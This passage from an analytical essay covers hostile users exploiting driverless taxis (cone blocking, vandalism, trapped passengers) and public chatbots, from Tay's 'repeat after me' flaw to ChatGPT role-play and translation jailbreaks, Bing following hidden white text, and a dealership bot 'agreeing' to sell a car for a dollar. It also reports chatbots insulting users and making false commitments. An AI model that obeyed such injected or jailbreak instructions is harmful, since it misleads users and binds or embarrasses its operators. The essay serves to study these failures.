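A driverless car has to avoid hitting people and objects, so anyone willing to get in its way can stop it. *Too Afraid to Drive*, a 2022 paper on driving software, calls the deliberate use of this caution "semantic denial of service". (An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it stops working.) The paper defines the attack as making the car stop or give up a turn or lane change that it needs to reach its destination. The software may be working as its makers intended during such an attack.

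*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study a milder version of the problem. A pedestrian who wants to cross the road and an approaching driver would each rather the other gave way, but both want to avoid a collision. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, with the pedestrian's first and the driver's second in each pair.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
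|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −100, −20 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If the pedestrian thinks the driver will yield with probability p, crossing is worth

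p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−100) = 101p − 100

Waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian should cross only if the probability that the driver stops is above 100/101, or about 99%. If one driver in 50 fails to stop, it is better to wait. A few careless drivers therefore keep pedestrians on the kerb, which benefits all the careful drivers.

If a car is certain to yield, crossing is always better than waiting. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to "behave with impunity" around driverless cars. He thought this could make cities better for walking, but that slow journeys might put people off using the cars. Manufacturers have good reason to make their cars always yield. The Maclean's article *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* notes that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles.

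Millard-Ball's pedestrian crosses and lets the car go, but a hostile one may want to stay in the road and keep the car stuck for as long as possible. With a human driver, each minute carries some risk that the driver will lose patience and push past, or get out and start a fight. An empty driverless car poses neither risk, so the blocker has reason to stay until they get bored or someone intervenes.

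A company can't stop people from blocking its cars by building cars that occasionally run someone over, but it can make blocking less worthwhile. If blocking a car for one minute is worth 1 to a person and a fine would cost them 20 on the same scale, the fine deters them when the chance of having to pay it is above 5%.

### Waymo's test vans in Arizona

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, began testing vans in Chandler, near Phoenix, in 2017. Police there recorded at least 21 attacks on the vans in about two years. Pulse Uganda's *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes people throwing rocks, slashing a tyre and threatening an employee with a length of pipe. Police arrested one man who pointed a revolver at a van and its backup driver.

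According to KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), some drivers tried to force Waymo's vans off the road, and one Jeep was involved in at least six of these attempts. Waymo's employees took control from the software because, according to a police report, they could not tell what the other driver would do. This interrupted the tests, and switching from software to human control can itself be dangerous.

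Another resident, Charles Pinkham, got Waymo to change its routes by standing in front of a van while drunk. The employee inside told police that the company would rather stop sending vans to the area than press charges. Pinkham received a warning.

Waymo's backup drivers at the time told police in several cases that the company preferred not to prosecute, and Waymo was often unwilling to hand over video. A manager said Waymo was worried about disruption to its testing. The company denied that it was trying to avoid bad publicity. It also told KTAR News, in *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019), that only a handful of incidents had merited a police report.

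### Cones, fires and fifty taxis

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped until someone removed the cones. The group objected to more cars on the streets, to the cameras the cars carry, and to cars that had blocked emergency crews. Waymo called the cones vandalism. California's regulator was about to decide whether the two companies could charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, and it approved the expansion in August.

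The cones are one of the clearest examples of a user-triggered failure on the road because they took working taxis out of service, usually without damaging them. Other attackers in the city were violent, including a man with a hatchet who chased several Cruise taxis, sometimes with passengers inside (Fortune, 2025).

On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo car, broke its windows and set it on fire with a firework. In June 2025, people at protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles burned at least five more Waymo cars, which led the company to stop serving the downtown area for a time. The software had little to do with these failures, because a human driver may also be unable to drive away once a crowd has surrounded the car.

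A prank later that year disrupted Waymo's service without doing any damage. Riley Walz, a software engineer, said in October that he had got about 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street in San Francisco at the same time. Nobody got in, and he said that Waymo stopped offering rides within two blocks until the next morning. Like the drivers who logged off together at Reagan National Airport, Walz's group used the app as anyone could, but gave the company a false picture of demand. They each reportedly paid a $5 fee for not turning up, or about $250 in total.

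By 2025 Waymo was taking a harder line on vandalism. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was working with police to "pursue the people who are committing these crimes" (O'Kane, 2025, *Waymo co-CEO on robotaxi vandalism*). San Francisco prosecutors had already charged Walker Reed Quinn with felony vandalism over four attacks on its cars. DMNews' *Waymo Driverless Taxis Face Wave of Vandalism in US Cities* says that he stamped on the windscreen of one with a passenger inside, and that another person slashed the tyres of 17 cars.

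### Trapped passengers in 2026

A driverless car that can't drive away from an attacker is much more dangerous when there are people in it. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco spent six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot". SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and that nobody could override the software. The car drove off only when the man had wandered far enough away. Fulop stopped using Waymo at night.

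In May two people attacked a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina district and shattered the windscreen in front of Sherman Watson, who was in the passenger seat. He was stuck for about ten minutes and thought his life was in danger. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car.

Police classified the attack as malicious mischief. Waymo would not give Watson its video of the incident, and police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Watson, the victim of the most frightening part of the attack, therefore had little control over whether anyone investigated it.

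Sometimes a locked car with no driver protects its passengers. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying the speaker Anders Sorman-Nilsson and tried to open the doors. The doors stayed shut and the windows held. He told the New York Times that he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and made him hand over his phone or wallet. The cameras were also recording. His experience doesn't contradict Fulop's and Watson's, because a locked car protects well against people who want to get in but much less well against someone determined to smash it.

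Attacks also affect people outside the car. On 11 July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction in East Hollywood and tore parts off it, and traffic came to a standstill. Police arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. According to IBTimes Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*, it was unclear whether anyone was in the car.

Driverless taxis have also blocked traffic without interference from vandals. They stopped in the street during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes one breaking down on 4 July 2026 and others queuing behind it instead of going around. An empty Waymo also caught fire that night after driving over a firework, but there are no reports that anyone aimed the firework at it. Counting blocked streets or burned cars without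 checking the cause of each would therefore overstate the effect of hostile users.

Vandalism laws work much less well against people who obstruct driverless taxis than against people who damage them, as the latest campaign has shown. Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026, and by late November police believed that one man had thrown eggs at its cars about 30 times. He had also obstructed them with his Toyota and with traffic cones. The police had pictures of him and knew which car he drove. But Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the district attorney's office said it did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Waymo disagreed, since it had taken cars out of service and paid up to $2,000 for cleaning. Officials were still investigating.

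### How often people attack

Waymo pointed out in 2018 that its vans were driving more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona and that attacks affected only a small fraction of them. At 25,000 miles a day, the vans would have driven about 18 million miles in two years, so the 21 attacks known to police in Chandler would amount to slightly more than one per million miles. The real rate was probably higher, because the fleet presumably drove less at first and the mileage covers all of Arizona, not just Chandler.

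By December 2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. At the old rate, they would be attacked between four and five times a week. The Denver man alone carried out about two and a half attacks a week, if his 30 eggings took place over 12 weeks. So it would be rash to conclude that attacks have become rarer per mile, although egging a car is less serious than most of the attacks in Chandler.

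Attacks that cause serious crashes seem to be very rare. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Another driver seems to have hit the Waymo on purpose in only one of them, by backing into it twice. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. But this count leaves out attacks that smash windows or trap passengers, such as the one on Fulop, because they aren't crashes.

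A few people are responsible for a large share of the known incidents. The Jeep driver's six attempts would make up more than a quarter of the Chandler total if police counted each separately. Quinn faced charges over four attacks, and one person slashed the tyres of 17 cars. One arrest could therefore prevent many attacks, and the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people dislike driverless cars.

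### What the attackers wanted

The best evidence about motives comes from people who explained themselves. Safe Street Rebel published its objections. The man with the revolver told Chandler police that he despised driverless cars, and mentioned a woman whom an Uber test car had killed in nearby Tempe. Erik and Elizabeth O'Polka, the couple with the Jeep, said that one of the vans had nearly hit their ten-year-old son. Ryan Randazzo, the reporter who first covered the attacks, said that almost none were responses to how the vans drove, and attributed them to a more general unease. The O'Polkas appear to be an exception, though Elizabeth also said that her husband "finds it entertaining to brake hard" in front of the vans.

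Protest and amusement can be hard to tell apart even when the attacker is willing to talk. Walz's mass booking was a joke, and most of the children in Osaka were curious or enjoying themselves. The people on e-bikes in Los Angeles appear to have been robbers, but nobody seems to have caught them.

Anger about jobs is a popular explanation, but there is less direct evidence for it. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared driverless cars to strikebreakers and said that people were "lashing out justifiably", but he was interpreting other people's behaviour. The man who shouted about giving money to a robot may have had jobs in mind. The Denver man's car belonged to a company that leases to ride-hailing drivers, so he may compete with Waymo for passengers, but he has not explained himself publicly. The motives for the East Hollywood attack and hitchBOT's destruction are unknown. The Los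 Angeles fires were set during protests about immigration raids, and the cars may have been convenient targets.

### Safety and consent

The companies mainly argue that the caution that makes their cars easy to stop also saves lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting those a person would typically report to police (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo itself estimates that its cars have 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. If that is roughly right, the added safety justifies a design that lets people bully the cars.

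Critics reply that safety per mile is the wrong measure. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) argues that driverless taxis may add car journeys and draw people away from public transport, which is safer still. It also notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, but this is weak evidence either way because the change is tiny and Waymo's cars make up a small part of the city's traffic. The argument about extra journeys is stronger, because driverless taxis could have a low crash rate per mile and still add car journeys.

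The protesters also object that nobody consulted them. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," Elizabeth O'Polka said. State and local officials had welcomed the tests, but residents could not opt out of them as a customer can avoid a product, and a child playing in the street bears the risk whether or not his parents approve. This is a strong reason to give towns a say in where companies test. It does not justify driving head-on at a van with an employee inside, which endangers a person who had no say in the company's decision far more than the cars endangered the neighbourhood.

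Putting a cone on an empty taxi is easier to defend because it is nonviolent and reversible, and it draws attention to a real weakness. But the protester can't control where the car stops or who is stuck behind it. In October 2025, a routing error led a Waymo to stop in a lane of a San Francisco freeway. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. No hostile user was involved, but someone who stopped a driverless car on a fast road could cause the same kind of crash.

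Waymo could let its software or a remote operator push a car forward when someone attacks it. The software would then have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk or confused pedestrian, or the operator would have to do so from a video feed in a few seconds. A passenger may be trapped while an attacker breaks the window if the car stays still, but moving forward could kill someone who was only standing in the road.

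## Tay and the public chatbots of 2016 to 2022

A person can steer a chatbot from anywhere by typing, but has to be in the street to stop a driverless taxi. If the chatbot posts its replies in public, that person can make a company publish things it would never choose to publish. This happened to Microsoft in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter bot it withdrew after about 16 hours.

### XiaoIce and the Coca-Cola campaign

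Before Tay, Microsoft had launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, and by 2016 some 40 million people were using it. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a vice president in charge of research, wrote that XiaoIce's success made the company wonder whether such a program would do as well in a "radically different cultural environment". Tay, which imitated an American teenager, was its first attempt to find out. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like what followed Tay's release.

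XiaoIce's experience in China was a poor guide to how American users would treat Tay. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017) notes that observers have only been able to speculate about why XiaoIce escaped Tay's fate. Censorship probably helped, since people who expect the authorities to read their messages have less reason to bait a bot. Even so, the Chinese company Tencent reportedly removed XiaoIce from a messaging service in 2017 after the bot told users that its dream was to go to America.

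A Coca-Cola campaign from February 2015, about 13 months before Tay, was a better guide to the risk of misuse. People could reply to an unpleasant tweet with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, and a program would rearrange the tweet's characters into a cheerful picture, such as a smiling mouse. The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015) reports that Gawker built a Twitter bot, @MeinCoke, to send in lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Coca-Cola's account turned them into pictures for several hours before its staff noticed and stopped the campaign.

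Gawker's editor, Max Read, had already got Coca-Cola's account to post a white supremacist slogan. ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* quotes his defence that this was little different from asking a brand for a retweet, and he asked whether Coca-Cola would retweet Hitler. The company called Gawker's bot an unfortunate attempt to turn the campaign into something it wasn't. Both were right, since Gawker caused the failure on purpose and Coca-Cola's program would have done the same for anyone. The program did not learn or compose text. It only copied what strangers sent it, which Tay could also do.

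### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, telling users that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. The main events of the day are below, in US Eastern time. The first and last tweets and Quinn's complaint can be timed to the minute because Twitter's ID numbers encode when each tweet was sent.

- **8:14 am:** Tay posted its first tweet, a greeting to the world. At first it mostly exchanged banter and weak jokes with its followers.
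- **About 2 pm:** Someone posted about Tay on /pol/, a far-right board on the forum 4chan. According to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, the thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations, many on the board's favourite themes, such as praise for Hitler. Users of another forum, 8chan, joined in.
- **9:31 pm:** Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of the Gamergate harassment campaign, complained that people had needed only hours to ruin the bot. Another user had got Tay to insult her.
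- **Late evening:** Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up". The screenshot is marked 10:25 pm, though its time zone is unknown.
- **12:20 am:** Tay posted that it needed sleep after so many conversations, and Microsoft took it offline.

It had sent more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft deleted the worst of them, but copies survive in screenshots.

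A week later, Tay came back online and sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, most of them telling people that they were too fast and should take a rest, before Microsoft switched it off again. Microsoft said it had reactivated the account by mistake, so hostile users did not cause that failure.

### Copied, generated or learned

Offensive text could reach Tay's timeline in at least four ways, only one of which involves learning. In most accounts, however, Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a peer-reviewed study of how people saw the bot, also describes it as learning from users.

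The simplest method was to tell Tay to repeat what the user said next, which it usually did. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it didn't comment on such things, and the user then asked it to repeat one. This suggests that Microsoft had blocked certain topics in Tay's own replies, and that copied text bypassed the block. Users could also send a photo, and Tay would circle a face and add a caption. The captions came from a small stock, and a flattering one became offensive when the face was Hitler's.

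Tay also generated offensive replies that users had not dictated. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It made an offensive remark about Taylor Swift to an MIT Technology Review journalist who had done little to provoke it. It praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner in different tweets, and according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), nobody had dictated either opinion.

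These replies may have come from material that predated Tay's launch. *TayAndYou*, a critique by the machine learning researcher Smerity, found that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity argued that many of the most-shared replies were near-copies of old tweets and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who wrote the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), thought that some of Tay's behaviour came from hand-written rules in an old open-source chatbot library. He thought poor testing had left the rule for repeating things in place.

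The evidence that Tay learned from its users is that it seemed to get worse during the day and began to raise far-right themes with people who had not mentioned them. But a program that learned nothing would also have looked worse as more people asked it loaded questions. Some changes also look like the work of Microsoft's staff. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Tay at first seemed to support Gamergate, then began to answer questions about it with near-identical messages condemning it. Learning from Gamergate's supporters would have had the opposite effect.

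Nobody has published a count of how many tweets fell into each category. The Verge searched Tay's timeline and concluded that many of the nastiest tweets were copies. *Repeat After Me* (2016), a post by a security blogger on flyingpenguin, claims that the objectionable tweets were "almost always" dictated, based on what he said was an analysis of tens of thousands of tweets. He published only a small, non-random sample, so his claim is hard to check. Dictation probably accounts for most of the worst tweets, since it was the easiest method and left the clearest traces. It is still unclear whether Tay learned anything that day.

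Microsoft could answer this question by using its own records to compare Tay's replies to ordinary questions before and after the 4chan thread appeared. Lee admitted a "critical oversight" but did not say what it was. At launch, Fortune (2016) noted that the company had not described the technology beyond "relevant public data", AI and material written by staff, including improvisational comedians. Microsoft has not said publicly which data it used, how many tweets were offensive, how many people took part in the attack, or how closely its staff were watching.

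### Microsoft's account of the attack

Lee wrote that the team had built "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". If this description is accurate, the tests had the wrong aim. Testing whether a conversation is pleasant will reveal rude or confusing answers to friendly questions, but to find the failures that 4chan users found, testers have to try to get an offensive answer and keep changing methods until one appears. Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against people trying to corrupt it.

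Lee also blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". This was partly fair, since people on two forums did share methods and results. But coordination wasn't necessary, because one person could dictate a tweet with a single instruction, as Gawker had shown on its own against Coca-Cola. The forums explain why there were so many offensive tweets and screenshots of them, but not why Tay could post such tweets.

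Microsoft's last defence was that a company cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", and must sometimes learn in public. That is reasonable for subtle attacks but a weak excuse for a bot that copied strangers' words. An NPR report carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2016) noted that developers usually teach chatbots not to repeat words such as "Hitler". In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that the established state of the art was higher than that and that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", although she gave the company credit for accepting responsibility.

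### Was it foreseeable?

The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that Microsoft should have expected the outcome because Tay was learning software, which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions.

1. Ordinary software stops changing when a company releases it, so its developers can test it against a specification and trace later errors to the code.
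2. Learning software keeps changing after release, partly under the control of the people who use it.
3. Its developers therefore cannot be confident about how it will behave, and they know this in advance.
4. Releasing it to the public without extra precautions is reckless, and not knowing what it will do is no excuse.

Their proposed precautions include a controlled environment for early learning, openness about what the developers don't know, more testing and filtering, and something like the ethics boards that review university experiments on people. They also want staff to monitor the software closely, especially in the first 24 hours. They think this would have kept every offensive tweet out of public view, and that the attackers would have assumed Tay was immune.

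This would work only if people approved each tweet before it went out. Someone who needs five seconds to check a tweet can check 12 a minute, so eight or nine people working at once could have kept up with Tay's 100 tweets a minute. Two shifts, with fewer than 20 people in total, would have covered the whole time Tay was online. Human checks would cost too much for a service like XiaoIce, with 40 million users. But Tay was an experiment on its first day, and *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile, Until it Turned into a Racist* (Ingram, 2016) quotes the analyst Azeem Azhar, who also thought manual moderation was feasible for the first few days.

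The argument's main weakness is the assumption that Tay learned. If Thomas and the security blogger are right, the worst tweets came from a fixed feature that worked as programmed. In that case, ordinary testing could have found the flaw, and the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with the failure. Microsoft would then look worse, because the flaw was easier to foresee than the three ethicists claim.

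Their conclusion is also very general. Someone who expects learning software to do something unexpected still doesn't know what to test. The Coca-Cola campaign was a more useful warning because it showed a particular flaw, repeating strangers' text under a company's name, and the sort of person who would exploit it. Whatever foresight companies in general owe the public, Microsoft could reasonably have missed an unusual attack on Tay's learning. It had much less excuse for missing the repetition flaw.

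### Zo

Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, in December 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft made two main changes. Zo talked to people in private messages, first on Kik and later on Facebook Messenger and other services, so a bad reply became public only if somebody shared it. Bots that reply in public lack this protection. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft also programmed Zo to avoid politics, religion and other sensitive subjects, much as Azhar had recommended for Tay.

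People still got past the restrictions. In July 2017 a journalist received a reply that called the Quran "very violent", although he had not asked about the book. Microsoft said it had corrected the problem. The filters also blocked harmless messages. In 2018 the news site Quartz reported that Zo would shut down a conversation when a user mentioned words such as "Jewish" or "Middle East", even if they were only describing their own life. A blocklist matches words regardless of the user's purpose, so it blocks a Jewish teenager talking about school as well as a troll using the same word.

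Microsoft closed Zo in stages during 2019, after more than two and a half years. The design succeeded if judged by how long Zo stayed online, but private messages hid failures from outsiders, so nobody can say how often hostile users got what they wanted.

### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted about 750,000 users in roughly three weeks. Scatter Lab's chief executive said the company had expected harassment of Luda because users had harassed its earlier bots. The company blocked certain keywords and did not feed users' conversations straight back into the bot.

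Members of an online forum soon shared ways to draw Luda into sexual conversation using words the filter did not cover. Other users asked it about minorities, and it gave contemptuous replies about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab suspended it in January 2021 and apologised. Like Microsoft, the company had prepared for some kinds of abuse but still had to withdraw its bot, partly because users could too easily get around a list of forbidden words.

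The contemptuous replies were a different problem. Luda chose its answers from about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, which Scatter Lab had collected through its other services. Someone who asked Luda what it thought of lesbians could get a real person's prejudice without any trick. This is close to what Smerity suspected of Tay. Stopping Luda from learning from its users protected it against people trying to retrain it, but did not remove the prejudice already in its stock of replies.

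Some replies also contained what appeared to be real people's names and addresses. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won in April 2021 for misusing the messages. The company itself caused that part of the scandal. Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that composed new replies.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 as a public demonstration in August 2022, only for adults in the United States. It was a language model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet. Users had to acknowledge that it might make false or offensive statements and agree not to provoke them on purpose. They could also flag bad replies. Meta collected the conversations to train later models, so no user could change the bot for everyone else that same day.

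Journalists and other users tested BlenderBot 3 at once. Within days, people had posted replies in which it claimed that Donald Trump was still president, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, creepy. Some of these replies followed leading questions, but others answered ordinary ones. Having users promise not to provoke a bot is unlikely to stop anyone who wants to, and it does nothing to prevent such replies to ordinary questions.

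Unlike Microsoft with Tay, Meta left the demonstration running and closed it later. It reported that users gave feedback on 260,000 messages and flagged 0.11% of them, about 290, as inappropriate. At Tay's pace, the same rate would have produced more than 100 inappropriate tweets in a day. The figure may be too low, because a user who tricks the bot into saying something offensive has little reason to report it.

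In a 2022 study, Meta's researchers also looked at how to learn from the public without learning from trolls. They compared methods that judge each piece of feedback separately with methods that judge the user who sent it. Judging the user generally worked better, because a troll tends to behave badly more than once. However, a patient troll can build up trust first, which is also a weakness of moderation systems that weigh complaints by each account's record.

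## Jailbroken chatbots since 2022

Users could make Tay post something offensive with a single instruction. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and later chatbots refuse many requests, so a hostile user first has to get them to break their rules. Users have done this to general assistants, a video game character and the customer service bots of ordinary companies.

### How people talk a model out of its rules

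A language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next:

P(next token | operator's instructions + conversation so far)

A chatbot receives the operator's instructions and the user's messages as one stream of text, so both affect its output. The software marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part priority, but that priority is only a learned tendency. In CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI calls such instructions "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". An online checkout with a 10% limit on discounts rejects an 80% discount however the customer asks, whereas a chatbot with the same limit in its instructions is merely unlikely to offer one.

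Developers also train models to refuse certain requests by giving them examples, but a model tends to refuse only requests that resemble those examples. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan note that a chatbot that won't explain how to make a biological weapon might put the same details into a story, or might accept a forbidden request that appears in a picture. Harmful requests framed as fiction are hard to block because chatbots are meant to write stories, and a developer who blocked every story about crime would lose many honest users.

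Long conversations can also make a chatbot easier to manipulate. If the operator's instructions run to 300 words and each exchange adds 150, the instructions make up half of the text the model is working from after two exchanges and less than 4% after 50. Their influence doesn't shrink in exact proportion, but by then most of the text is a conversation that the user has steered, and the model tends to continue it in the same vein.

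Schneier and Raghavan also blame the way developers train models to please people and to answer rather than admit ignorance. A drive-through worker can say she needs to ask her boss, but a chatbot usually just replies. They call prompt injection unsolvable at one point, then concede that nobody knows whether a model could be immune to it. The second claim seems safer, since at least some jailbreaks work much less reliably on newer models.

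### ChatGPT and the jailbreak forums

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes how people shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on Reddit and other forums. Users often asked the chatbot to play a character who would ignore its rules. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, started a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. This meant that people who weren't good at persuading a chatbot could copy methods that others had already tested.

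The site also showed OpenAI what to fix. One role-play jailbreak got the original ChatGPT model to explain how to pick a lock, but worked only occasionally on its successor, GPT-4. Another, which presented the request as a translation job, could still get GPT-4 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, expected "sort of a race" in which old jailbreaks stop working and users find new ones.

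OpenAI said it encouraged users to push the limits of its models, though it would warn, suspend or ban those who kept asking for things its policies forbid. Its president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. Some users who jailbroke its models were giving OpenAI information it wanted, even though they were getting around the models' rules.

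### Ten days of Bing

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023, and early users soon posted strange conversations with it. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*, the chatbot called one user an enemy and told another that it was never wrong. A New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires, and *Bing Unbound* reports that it declared its love for him and told him that he and his wife did not love each other.

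On 17 February, ten days after the unveiling, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could "confuse" the underlying model. In a follow-up post, it said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, which was why it was testing Bing in public with a limited group. The company had learned something since Tay, because it started with a preview and shortened the conversations instead of withdrawing the bot.

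It is less clear that hostile users caused the trouble. Microsoft said people could provoke Bing, but the reporter's questions were unusual rather than deceptive, and there is no sign that he wanted a declaration of love. Riedl's experiment was a clearer case of steering. He hid a false detail about himself in white text on his web page, and a day or two later he got Bing to repeat it. Capping the length of conversations does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

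The cap also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but the five-question limit also cut off much shorter ones. Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft soon allowed six questions per session. By 8 March it allowed ten per session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends (2023).

### An hour of Darth Vader

Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its video game Fortnite on 16 May 2025. The character replied to players with lines written by a Google language model, in an imitation of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice used with his family's permission. Players got him to swear almost immediately, and GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes Epic as saying that it released a fix within 30 minutes. The whole episode, from launch to fix, took about an hour, according to the headline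 of Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader Has Only Been Live For An Hour*.

In one exchange, Fortnite's AI-powered Darth Vader repeated a player's crude remark and then told the player off for vulgarity. Getting the bot to repeat users' words had also been the easiest way to make Tay offensive nine years earlier. Epic said the swearing should not happen again, but it had to make further fixes that day. According to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), one of these fixes addressed Vader's answer to a prompt about "carcinogens". Blocking swear words is quick, but players can still lead the character to an offensive remark through a harmless-looking subject that no blocklist includes.

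### The one-dollar car

A company's customer service bot can embarrass its operator as these chatbots did, and it can also appear to make commitments. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville in California. He noticed that the chat window said "powered by ChatGPT", so he asked it for a short Python program, and it wrote one. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) describes how his screenshots spread and drew in other people. One of them, technology executive Chris Bakke, told the bot to agree with whatever he said. It then agreed to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar and, using words he had given it, called the offer legally binding.

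The dealership did not honour the deal, and Bakke seems to have been joking. Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, took it off that dealer's site. Fullpath said users had made 3,000 attempts to get silly replies and that 99% had failed (Fullpath (2023)). That would still leave about 30 successes, and only those were worth sharing as screenshots. Business Insider confirmed from some of the logs that the bot had often refused. Fullpath's claim that "the system performed exactly as designed" is less convincing, since a car dealer presumably does not want a bot that offers cars for a dollar.

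Fullpath had been selling the bots for about six months, to several hundred dealers by its own estimate. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that normal shoppers ask about brake lights and service appointments. He was probably right, and that explains how a bot can work for months before anyone notices what it will do for someone trying to break it.

### Poetry from DPD

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp lost patience with the delivery company DPD's chatbot while trying to find a missing parcel. Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024) reports that the chatbot could not tell him anything about the parcel or pass him to a human. He then asked it to swear and to write poems about how bad DPD was, and it did both. According to The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, more than a million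 people viewed his screenshots.

DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the bot, which it said it had used successfully for years. The update may well have removed some restriction, but Beauchamp still had to ask for the poems. The known harms to DPD were the loss of that part of its service and bad publicity. The bot had made no promises for DPD to honour. A working link to a human would probably have prevented the incident, because Beauchamp started playing with the bot only after it had failed to help him.

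### Free AI from Amazon

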